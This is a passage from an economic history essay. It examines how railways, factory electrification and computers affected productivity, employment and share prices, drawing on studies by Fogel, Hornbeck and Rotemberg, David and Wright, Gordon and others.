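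The lost farmland value comes to 3.2% of the economy's total output, not much more than Fogel's figure, because rent from farmland was a small part of national income. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) gives far larger estimates because it drops an assumption made in both earlier calculations, that every county already used the right amount of labour, materials and capital.

Census records show that manufacturers in an average county spent only about 80 cents on these inputs for each dollar of sales. If doubling the inputs doubles output, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume, an extra dollar of inputs would have brought in about $1.25. Monopoly pricing and scarce credit were among the likely reasons firms didn't expand. Railways left those obstacles in place but gave firms more customers, and each extra dollar firms spent on inputs created a surplus of about 25 cents.

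Hornbeck and Rotemberg digitised census tables for 1860, 1870 and 1880 to measure how railways affected productivity, which they define as the value of a county's output minus the cost of its inputs. A county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than average gained 20% in productivity. Most of the gain came from using more inputs, and little from using the same inputs better.

They estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower even with the same total population. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the direct cost of transport brings the loss to 8.2%, three times his figure. If fewer immigrants had come, leaving the population smaller but workers' living standards unchanged, the loss would have been 27%. That larger loss reflects a much smaller population as well as lower productivity, so it is a poor guide to income per person.

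All these results depend on what the missing 20 cents in each dollar of sales represent. If part of that was a cost the census missed, expansion was worth less than Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate. They have a stronger case that a social saving is no longer an upper limit when cheap transport expands other industries that were too small to begin with.

### Towns and jobs

The share of people in England and Wales who lived in towns rose from 34% in 1801 to 75% in 1891. Railways can't have started this rise, since the share had already reached 48% by 1841, when the network was still small. *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales* (Bogart, You and colleagues, 2022) tracks more than 9,000 parishes and other small places through the census to estimate how much railways added.

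Railway companies built stations where they expected traffic, so places with stations might have grown quickly even without them. Bogart and colleagues therefore worked out the cheapest routes for linking the large towns, given the terrain. They compared places that happened to lie on these routes with places that did not, leaving out those close to the large towns.

Having a railway station by 1851 raised a place's population growth by 0.87 percentage points a year over the next 40 years, making its population about 40% larger than it would otherwise have been. By 1881, the share of its men working in farming had fallen 12 percentage points more than it would have without the station, and the share in manufacturing and similar work had risen 6 points more.

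Some of this growth displaced growth in nearby places. Places 3 to 15 kilometres from a station grew more slowly than places more than 20 kilometres away, and stations had almost no effect on the 60% of places that were least densely populated in 1801. The largest 5% of places held 55% of the population in 1851 and 68% in 1891. Bogart and colleagues estimate that the 1891 share would have been 62% without railways, so railways account for a little over two-fifths of the increase.

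Railways changed where people lived and worked more clearly than they changed the national mix of jobs. Between 1851 and 1871, the share of men in farming fell from 27% to 19% nationally, but the share in manufacturing and similar work rose only from 45% to 46%. Much of the factory employment that stations attracted had probably moved from elsewhere in the country. Hornbeck and Rotemberg similarly found that better market access expanded American counties' economies generally, without systematically shifting them from farming to manufacturing.

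### The railway mania of the 1840s

Private investors, most of them new to the stock market, paid for almost all of Britain's railways. Parliament approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's budget and more than twice what it spent on the military. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that the same share of GDP, about 7%, would have been over $1 trillion in the United States when he wrote.

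Share prices peaked long before the spending did. The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) peaked at 1,984 in August 1845 and fell 66% to its low of 673 in April 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in a northern line. They were issued at £50, rose to £120, paid a 10% dividend for some years, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

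Accounting fraud made the scandal worse, but Odlyzko (2012) argues in *The Railway Mania* that the basic problem was overbuilding. Promoters promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and that each mile would bring in £2,000 a year before running expenses, or 10% of its cost. The lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500, or 2.5% to 5%. People travelled and shipped far more than before, but track grew faster than traffic. Between 1844 and 1850 the network tripled in length, while its total revenue did not quite double.

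Campbell and Turner checked the lists of people who subscribed for shares in new railways and found few gullible amateurs. Women and clergymen provided 1.2% of the capital and merchants 31%. Business people and investors who lived near a line chose better projects than inexperienced investors did, while railway directors did no better than other experienced investors. This makes it harder to blame the boom on naive buyers, although experienced people can also misjudge an industry. Odlyzko argues that they did, because investors ignored reliable, existing methods for estimating traffic.

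*'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) used daily share prices to test whether British railway shares fell because risk grew as the whole economy came to depend on railways. Pastor and Veronesi favour that explanation for American railways in the 1850s, but the paper found little evidence for it in Britain. Disappointing costs and revenues are a simpler explanation of the British crash, and the figures for individual lines support it.

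Railway shares recovered somewhat after 1850 and never fell as low again that century. The major lines cut their dividends but kept paying them. Even so, *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were commercially "great failures", and few people thought the investors who paid for the network had received a fair reward.

### How far apart the losses and the gains were

Investors lost money in the five years after share prices peaked in August 1845, and most of the productivity gains came in the following two decades. Between 1830 and 1850, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, of which 0.14 came from laying track and buying trains. The other 0.02 came from railways becoming more efficient, and this contribution rose to 0.14 points a year between 1850 and 1870. The middle of that later period was about 15 years after the peak in share prices. Population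 continued to shift towards places with stations for at least 40 years.

Rapid railway building in the 1840s caused both the shareholders' losses and the public's gains. About two-thirds of the lines in use in 1851 had opened since 1844. The new lines gave many places their first station, but they also spread the traffic over so many miles that shareholders earned little per mile. American railways also benefited the public far more than their owners. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that in 1890 each $100 invested in them produced $48 a year in benefits, of which the railways kept 7%, or a little over $3.

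But heavy losses were avoidable. An earlier British railway mania, in the mid-1830s, was about half as large. Its shares also fell at first, but the lines earned good profits once they opened, and investors came to think the crash had been premature. That success encouraged many people to buy railway shares in 1845.

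## What did electricity change?

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity to drive machinery in American factories. By 1929, electric motors provided 78%. Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883, but most of the gain in productivity came about 40 years later, in the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains the delay using the reports of engineers and factory owners who lived through the change.

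### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were working. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

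The first electric factories kept the shafts that had carried power from steam engines to the machines. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, engineers put motors in the basement next to the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factory owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A workshop with no orders could switch its motor off, and factories that made the change typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving on fuel cut total costs by less than 1%.

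The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the production steps, so materials travelled less far. Cranes could reach any part of the floor, skylights let in daylight, and operators could control each machine's speed precisely. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These estimates came from early enthusiasts, so they may be too high for the average factory. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

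Unit drive spread slowly for several reasons. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes and drills that they had built for belts. Power companies became the main suppliers of electricity to factories only between 1909 and 1919. Above all, few owners would scrap a working plant. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

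The national figures that Devine compiled show the delay. The two productivity columns set the 1899 level at 100.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour in American factories grew by only 1.2% a year in the two decades before 1919, while electricity went from a novelty to the main source of power. Over the next decade, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. In 1929 the factories made 64% more than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

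The economist Paul David made this delay famous in his essay "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He argued that a new source of power brings its full benefits only after people have rebuilt the production system around it. This rebuilding is also an example of the unrecorded investment behind the productivity J-curve.

### What else happened in the 1920s

In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and the historian Gavin Wright report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

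In the 1920s, TFP growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where TFP had already grown exceptionally fast in the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad productivity growth to yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and uneven growth to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, whereas Harberger had found the mushroom pattern in American data for the 1970s and 1980s.

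TFP grew much faster in manufacturing, however, than in the private economy as a whole. Over the decade, it rose by 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming. Across the private economy it rose by 22%, or about 2% a year.

Changes in capital per unit of output are the best evidence that electricity was responsible. Between 1899 and 1909, this ratio rose in all 17 industry groups for which David and Wright had figures. In the 1920s it fell in 15 of them, and the fall was linked to how far an industry had electrified. Unit drive saves capital because a factory without heavy shafts can have lighter walls and a single storey, materials pass through it faster, and engineers can change one department without shutting down the rest.

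David and Wright still think that technology alone cannot explain the surge. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived each year, but the war and then new laws cut off the flow. After 1920, inflation-adjusted hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully, keeping them longer, and hiring more people with a high-school education, who could learn new routines quickly. The war may also have postponed investment in new factories, in which case part of the surge was catching up. Ford's assembly line spread in the same years, and David and Wright count it as part of electrification, which gives electricity a larger role in their account.

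Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020) report in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* that an earlier version of their paper credited electricity with half of the decade's acceleration. Crocker's figures imply a similar share. If every American factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 20% to 30%, output per hour would have grown by an extra 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points a year. That would explain roughly 40% to 60% of the actual acceleration of 4.4 points, and less if some factories switched earlier or never did.

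Manufacturing TFP growth slowed to slightly less than 2% a year from 1929 to 1937, years that included the Great Depression. That was still well above the rate before 1919, and David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

### Evidence of faster gains

Research on individual industries and factories suggests that electricity raised productivity sooner than the national figures imply. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) followed manufacturing industries in each US county from 1890 to 1940. Industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification had more to gain from electricity, and places near early hydroelectric plants could get it more easily. Combining these two differences let them separate the effect of electricity from the general progress of an industry or a place. They found "rapid and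 long-lasting" gains in output per worker, and that factories added capital and reorganised soon after electrifying.

In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) collected records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

Even if each factory gains quickly, national productivity can rise slowly when few factories convert at a time. If 3% of factories convert each year and each gains 20%, national productivity growth rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Much of the delay would then have come from factories waiting to electrify, rather than from the time needed to redesign them. The decision to electrify depended on the price of power and the age of the existing plant. Slow adoption doesn't explain everything, since motors already provided more than half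 of drive capacity by 1919 without much effect on national productivity. Many of those motors were still turning shafts for groups of machines, which would explain why the average gain was small even if the best factories gained a lot.

### Five countries, one technology

If electricity raised productivity wherever it spread, other industrial countries should have had a surge too. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) tested this in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, choosing electricity because economists hardly dispute that it is a general-purpose technology. They estimated how much electricity each manufacturing worker used in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, then compared growth in output per worker or per hour before the First World War with growth between the wars.

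| Country | Before the First World War | Between the wars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9% a year (1900–1913) | About 5% a year in the 1920s |
| Britain | Slower growth | Growth about twice as fast (1920–1938) |
| Japan | Large swings | Some acceleration, with uncertain timing |
| France | Under 1% a year (1872–1911) | About twice as fast in the 1920s, then stagnation |
| Germany | 2.1% a year (1886–1913) | 2.8% a year (1925–1938), not a statistically significant change |

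The three European countries adopted electricity at a similar pace, yet their productivity followed different paths. Britain's timing also fits the theory poorly, because productivity growth in its factories picked up in the 1920s even though they used about a third as much electricity per worker as American ones for most of the period. Even in the United States, Ristuccia and Solomou found only a mild improvement in the underlying productivity trend after separating it from the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s.

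Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Industries that increased their electricity use per worker fastest had slightly faster growth in output per worker, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in electrification account for about 5% of the variation in productivity growth. They conclude that electricity brought no general productivity bonus.

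This is a serious objection to treating David's account as a law, but a weaker one to his explanation of how American factories gained. David and Wright had already argued that the result depended on wages, schooling and management as well as on motors, so they had no reason to expect five equal surges. They contrast American high schools with a British system in which apprenticeships were declining and nothing adequate replaced them. But because their account can explain both a surge and its absence, it gives little help in predicting the next surge.

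The tests also have limits. Kilowatt-hours measure how much power a factory uses, and a factory with one large motor driving overhead shafts could use as much as a redesigned one. Five years is a short time to rebuild an industry, especially when those years include a depression and a recovery. The German series has a gap from 1914 to 1924, so a real improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance. By the mid-1930s the other four countries had only reached the American level of 1920, when the American surge was just beginning, so some of their gains may have come after the data end.

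David and Wright read the British and Japanese evidence more favourably. Annual TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group. In Japan, where small electric motors let workshops mechanise for the first time, TFP growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%. Faster growth after electrification was common, but its size and duration varied too much to forecast from the technology alone.

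### Farmers, machine operators and craftsmen

Between 1910 and 1940, farmers fell from 23.5% to 12.2% of American men with an occupation. Operatives, semi-skilled workers such as machine operators, rose from 11.7% to 18.2%. Power companies built lines where customers already wanted electricity, which made it hard for Gaggl and colleagues to tell how much of this change electricity caused. Researchers who study railway stations face the same problem.

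Gaggl and colleagues used the landscape to get around this. Steep rivers make good sites for hydroelectric dams, and from about 1920 high-voltage lines could carry cheap power from remote dams to surrounding counties. For nearly 2,900 counties, the researchers used the potential for hydroelectric power within 50 miles to predict the length of high-voltage lines in 1940. They then estimated how the predicted lines had affected men's jobs, accounting for each county's population density, industries and other characteristics in 1910.

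Each extra 100 kilometres of line raised the operatives' share of jobs by 0.86 percentage points and lowered the farmers' share by 0.72 points. Gaggl and colleagues scaled these effects to the average increase of 403 kilometres. On that basis, electrification accounts for 54% of the national rise in operatives and 26% of the decline in farmers. It also accounts for 36% of the rise in manufacturing's share of jobs and 24% of the fall in agriculture's.

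The effect came from thinly populated counties, where about 55% of Americans lived in 1910. The most densely populated seventh of counties showed no clear effect. Electricity seems to have brought factories to the countryside, so many men could leave farming without moving away.

The national percentages are much less certain than the direction of the change. The 403 kilometres is an average weighted by population, so it gives most weight to the dense counties where electricity had no clear effect. Using the plain average across counties, about 206 kilometres, would halve all four contributions. A direct comparison that ignores the landscape gives only 9% for operatives and 5% for farmers, although Gaggl and colleagues have good reason to think it understates the effect. As with railway stations, a factory that opened in one county may have replaced one that would otherwise have opened in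 another.

Factories also changed whom they hired. Gaggl and colleagues cite research by Rowena Gray, a co-author, which found that electrified plants needed more clerks, managers and operatives, and relied less on craftsmen who could make a product from start to finish. Yet in counties that gained power lines, the share of craftsmen rose by 0.41 percentage points for each 100 kilometres of line. Both findings can be true if each factory needed fewer craftsmen but more places had factories.

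Damron found that electrification raised average wages in North Carolina, though its effects on workers were mixed overall. Fiszbein and colleagues found that output and employment both grew where firms had been small before electrification. Where firms had been large, productivity rose but employment did not, perhaps because large firms faced less pressure to cut prices and sell more.

Total hours worked in manufacturing were lower in 1929 than in 1919, even though this was the decade when the sector's productivity grew fastest. Manufacturing's share of male jobs fell from 18.8% in 1920 to 17.3% in 1930, then rose to 22.9% by 1940. Part of that rise comes from better records, since the share of working men with no recorded industry fell from 11.7% to 3.7%.

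Electricity at first moved men out of farming, but when it later reached most farms, it slowed the movement out of agriculture. Only a third of farms had it by 1940. Gaggl and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, who found that electrification between 1930 and 1960 kept some families on the land by making rural life more comfortable. They also cite Daniela Vidart's estimate that electricity explains a third of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1960.

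### Who could profit from electricity?

The companies that sold power received only a small part of the value it created. A factory with yearly costs of $100,000 might spend $50,000 on materials, $47,000 on workers, machines and buildings, and $3,000 on power. If a redesign lets the same workers and machines produce 20% more, making the old quantity costs nearly $8,000 less, a saving of more than twice the power bill. The power company charges only for electricity, not for the better layout, and a factory that finds the price too high can generate its own.

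Power companies still grew enormously. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, and generated the rest themselves. Larger power stations were cheaper to run, and David and Wright report that the regional companies' state-regulated prices fell substantially, adjusted for inflation, from about 1914 to 1917. State regulation also freed the companies from town and city governments, which made it easier for investors to put money into holding companies that controlled many local suppliers.

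Holding companies could make a steady business a risky investment by borrowing to buy its shares. Suppose one borrows $80 to buy $100 of shares in local power companies, so its own shareholders' stake is $20. If the local shares fall by 10%, those shareholders lose half their money. If a second holding company has borrowed to buy shares in the first, its owners can lose everything. Samuel Insull merged small suppliers into one of the largest power systems, but his holding companies collapsed in 1932. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, which were popular in the 1920s boom, lost more than 90% of their value between 1929 and 1932.

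People kept using electric power and radio after the crash, and factories kept their new layouts. An investor who bought at the peak could therefore lose nearly everything on a technology that was still raising output per hour. According to Jovanovic's figures, investors who spread their money across the new companies of the 1920s and held their shares for decades did far better.

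## What did computers and the internet change?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Growth in output per hour in American business had slowed from 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5% a year afterward, although computers kept getting faster and cheaper.

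One simple explanation was that businesses did not yet own enough computers. Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year in the early 1990s but earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year. They had reached much the same conclusion in 1994, and saw no paradox, "just unrealistic expectations".

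Productivity growth doubled in about 1995 and halved again in about 2004, and forecasters missed both turning points. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reviews the figures available at the time. In early 1997, the official estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.8%, and the Congressional Budget Office expected about 1.2% a year for the next decade. A year later, better data on working hours and output had raised the 1996 estimate to 1.9%, and by 2007 it was 2.7%. Jorgenson and colleagues then made the opposite mistake by projecting growth of 2.5% a year for the following decade, about three years after the slowdown had begun.

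### Making computers and using them

Information technology (IT), which here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment, can raise productivity in two ways. Companies that use IT give each worker more capital, and IT producers get more output from the same inputs.

To estimate the gain from using IT, economists assume that all kinds of capital earn the same return after costs. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30% of its value to ageing and another 34% to falling prices. A $1,000 computer therefore had to bring in about $680 a year to cover those losses and earn the 4% that other capital earned. Because the required return is so high, a small stock of computers can account for noticeable growth, but only if companies were right to buy them.

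Economists infer the productivity gain from making IT from prices. If chips get much cheaper every year while labor and materials do not, chipmakers must be producing more from the same inputs, or they would go bankrupt. But falling profit margins can also lower prices, and chipmakers' margins narrowed after 1995, so part of the apparent improvement in technology came from tougher competition.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, applied these methods to all three periods.

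| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP growth in other businesses | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, workers' skills and adjustments | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Later data give slightly lower rates after 1995 but the same pattern. IT accounts for about half of the acceleration. The other half is faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in businesses that don't make IT. Growth accounting cannot explain this half because it calculates TFP growth as whatever is left after subtracting the contributions of measured inputs.

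IT's estimated contribution to the acceleration in productivity growth is larger in studies whose data stop around 2000. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of a one-point acceleration to IT. Nearly half a point came from using IT and a quarter of a point from making computers. Jorgenson and colleagues put IT's share at almost 80% for 1995–2000, but at only 24% when they compared 2000–2005 with the slow years before 1995. After 2000, growth in IT investment dropped from 22% a year to less than 2%, yet output per hour grew even faster than before.

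Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, which suggests that managers were cutting costs. Companies can do that only once. Workers and materials also moved between industries in ways that raised average output.

Another possibility is that the benefit from the computers of the 1990s was delayed, much as in the productivity J-curve. Basu and Fernald, in *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology*, found that data on US industries that use IT fit such a delay. If they are right, IT also accounts for some of the 0.90 points in the table, and its true share of the acceleration is more than half.

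### Six sectors or most of the economy?

Two 2001 studies of which industries' productivity growth had sped up reached conclusions that seem incompatible. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, compared 1995–1999 with 1987–1995 and found that output per worker grew faster in 38 of 61 industries and in eight of ten broad sectors, with growth slowing only in farming and mining. In *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), a study whose advisers Solow chaired, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, attributed nearly all of the acceleration to six of 59 sectors: retailing, wholesaling, securities trading, telecoms, semiconductors and computer manufacturing.

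Most of the difference between Stiroh's and McKinsey's results comes from how they counted. Stiroh asked whether productivity growth had sped up in the typical industry, while McKinsey weighted sectors by size and subtracted the losses from the gains. Outside the six sectors, 28 added 0.47 percentage points to national growth and 25 subtracted 0.46, for a net contribution of almost zero. Including the six, productivity growth rose in 34 of McKinsey's 59 sectors, or 58%, close to Stiroh's 62%.

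Both descriptions can be true. Suppose five sectors change national growth by +5, +2, +1, −1 and −2 tenths of a point. The total is +5, so the first sector "explains" all of it, even though three of the five improved. McKinsey's six sectors also extended well beyond technology to include retail and wholesale, which are large employers. The sectors whose productivity jumped in 1995 had about 30% of all workers, compared with at most 13% in any other year McKinsey examined.

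The two teams disagreed more seriously about computers. Stiroh's *Investing in Information Technology* groups industries by the share of their capital that was IT in 1995, before most of the acceleration. Weighted by employment, productivity growth rose by 3.7 percentage points in the two industries that made IT, 1.4 points in the 26 that used it heavily, and 0.1 points in the other 29. McKinsey instead compared the acceleration in each sector's IT capital with the acceleration in its productivity over the same years, and found a correlation of almost exactly zero.

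Both results make sense if computers take years to raise productivity. A company that bought its systems by 1995 and then learned to use them would support Stiroh's finding, while one that bought heavily in 1998 would seem to have gained little in McKinsey's comparison. But McKinsey's evidence is a reason not to credit IT with everything its heavy users achieved.

McKinsey's best example is Wal-Mart, which in 1987 had 9% of general merchandise sales and was at least 40% more productive than its competitors. By 1995 it had 27% of sales, and competition forced the others to copy its huge stores, wireless barcode scanners and electronic links with suppliers. Their productivity rose by 28% in four years. Scanners and software helped, but the size of the stores had nothing to do with computers. Online shopping was only 0.9% of retail sales in 2000.

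Banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, and hotels invested heavily in central reservation systems. Productivity growth slowed in both industries. Growth accounting still assumes that their computers earned a normal return, so it overstates IT's contribution to their output and understates their TFP by the same amount.

The stock market boom also raised measured productivity directly, so part of what looked like a change in the economy was a result of high share prices. Brokers handled more trades, fund managers earned more as the assets they managed rose in price, and banks arranged more mergers and share offerings. McKinsey attributed half of the productivity jump in the securities industry to the boom. Almost half of the jump in general merchandise retailing came from shoppers choosing more expensive goods, probably because they felt richer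 and more confident.

Productivity gains became less concentrated after the boom ended. In a later study, McKinsey Global Institute found that the top four sectors contributed 100% of the economy's productivity growth in 1998–2000, while the top seven contributed 75% in 2000–2003. Five of the largest contributors to the later acceleration were service industries.

### Was the revolution brief and narrow?

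Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the most prominent sceptic. In 1998 he argued that computers had limited uses in services, that each increase in speed and memory was worth less than the last, and that much of what people did on them produced nothing. A year later, he estimated how much productivity normally rises in a business boom and subtracted that from the recent acceleration. This left about 0.3 percentage points, all of it explained by computer manufacturing, so in his view the companies that bought the computers had gained nothing.

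Oliner and Sichel replied that revised national accounts had raised Gordon's own estimate of the underlying acceleration to about 0.5 points. Computer makers explained only 0.3 points of that, so the rest could have come from gains elsewhere. The 2001 recession challenged Gordon's view more seriously. If the boom had caused much of the acceleration, productivity growth should have fallen when the boom ended, but it rose. He then pointed to temporary causes, including cost cutting, the one-time invention of the internet, and the rush to replace systems that might fail in the year 2000. By 2012 he was arguing that IT had boosted productivity for only about a decade.

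Gordon was right that the boost was brief. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. He also found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that make IT or use it heavily, rather than in housing and finance, which suggests that exceptional gains from IT had ended. This also counts against Gordon's claim that the gains were narrow, because the industries that used IT must have had a boost from it before they could lose one.

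Nine years of growth at 3.06% instead of 1.56% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but growth did not stay above its historical average for long. From 1995 to 2012, output per hour grew by about 2.35% a year, barely more than the average of 2.25% since 1889. Some economists had expected far more. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001), in *Stock Markets in the New Economy*, thought that computers would make invention itself easier, and that productivity worldwide would probably grow faster than it had in the twentieth century.

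Optimists had several answers to Gordon. Byrne and colleagues argued in 2013 that computer chips were still improving rapidly and that official price indexes had understated the improvement. They projected productivity growth of about 1.8% a year and thought 2.5% was possible, but actual growth stayed well below 1.8% for the rest of the decade. In *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their work, Syverson pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed at a similar stage of electrification and then sped up again. One earlier recovery shows that a second wave is possible, but we can infer little from it about how likely one is.

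Another answer is that computers changed daily life more than GDP shows. People can now find a map, a medical explanation or a hotel room within seconds, often for free. This benefit is real, but economists who have tried to value it found it too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. McKinsey judged that counting the convenience of online banking would not have reversed the slowdown in retail banks' productivity growth, partly because few customers used it at the time. Employment data are stronger evidence of a change that average growth rates don't show.

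### Fewer jobs in the middle

Computers are good at work that people can reduce to explicit rules, such as keeping accounts, filing records and guiding machine tools. Many jobs built around such work paid middling wages. Programmers found it much harder to write rules for the judgements of managers and engineers, or for cleaning an untidy room or helping an elderly person to dress. As a result, well-paid professional work and low-paid personal services grew while middle-wage jobs declined, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

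David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tracked four groups of middle-skill jobs: sales, office work, skilled production and machine operation. Together they fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012.

Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found the same pattern in 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-paid occupations fell by 9.3 percentage points. The best-paid occupations gained 5.6 of those points and the lowest-paid 3.7. These countries had very different unions, minimum wages and school systems, so a common cause such as computers is plausible.

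Computers were not the only common cause. Companies also moved factory and office work abroad, and imports replaced some domestic production. Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel found that polarisation in the United States began in the 1950s, before most businesses had a computer. They attribute much of it to workers leaving manufacturing as its productivity rose, the process Baumol described. Computers probably strengthened an existing trend, but no single figure isolates their contribution.

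The loss of middle-skill jobs also continued after productivity growth had halved. Their share fell by three percentage points in the five years after 2007, although the recession accounts for part of that. The mix of jobs changed for decades, as productivity growth went from slow to fast and back to slow. Measured by lasting structural change, computers had a much larger effect than the growth figures alone would suggest.

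### Why old companies lost value first

Computers may have affected share prices two decades before productivity improved. Share prices in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell from 19.5 times annual profits in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later. Jovanovic and Jeremy Greenwood explain the 1973–1974 slump by arguing that investors expected the microprocessor to make established companies obsolete.

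Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic looked for signs that people had anticipated the boom. Saving fell in the 1970s, even though falling share prices make households poorer and should lead them to save more. Households that expect higher incomes from a new technology, however, have a reason to save less. Hobijn and Jovanovic also argued that an oil shock should hurt current profits more than distant ones, so share values should have risen relative to national income. Instead, that ratio fell by more than half.

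The reshuffle favored small companies first, then large ones. From 1974 to 1982, shares in small companies did nearly four times as well as the S&P 500, which fits the idea that large companies were slow to adapt. Takeovers of poorly performing companies surged from 1980, many financed with high-risk debt called junk bonds. By 1990 large companies had fully caught up. Jovanovic suggests that the threat of takeover, along with pay linked to share prices, forced their managers to adopt the new technology. An investor who bought small companies in 1982 because of their recent gains would have done worse by 1990 than one who bought large companies.

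John Laitner and Dmitriy Stolyarov proposed a related model in 2003. It concerns Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment. The ratio is usually above 1 because companies own knowledge as well as physical assets, but it was below 1 for US business as a whole between 1974 and 1984.

In Laitner and Stolyarov's model, a major invention makes much existing knowledge and some equipment obsolete. Suppose a company has machines that would cost $100 to replace and know-how worth $50, so its shares are worth $150 and q is 1.5. If a new technology makes the know-how worthless and a fifth of the machines useless, the shares fall to $80. Because statisticians still count the machines at $100, q drops to 0.8. It recovers as companies build up knowledge suited to the new technology. Laitner and Stolyarov emphasise value that had disappeared, while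 Greenwood and Jovanovic emphasise value that was growing in private companies, where ordinary shareholders could not invest.

Inflation is a serious alternative to both explanations. It was high for most of the period when shares were cheap, and it fell in the early 1980s as share prices recovered. Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that investors had undervalued shares because they misunderstood how inflation affects profits. The falls in IT-intensive sectors favour the technology explanation, but they can't show how much of the slump technology caused.

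### The Nasdaq after 2000

The Nasdaq index closed at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and at 1,114 on 9 October 2002, a fall of 78%. It did not close above its old peak until April 2015. The cause may have been mania or, as Pastor and Veronesi argue, a rational response to risk that had spread across the economy. Productivity kept growing in spite of the fall. By 2006, output per hour was about 19% higher than in 2000, while the Nasdaq was at less than half its peak.

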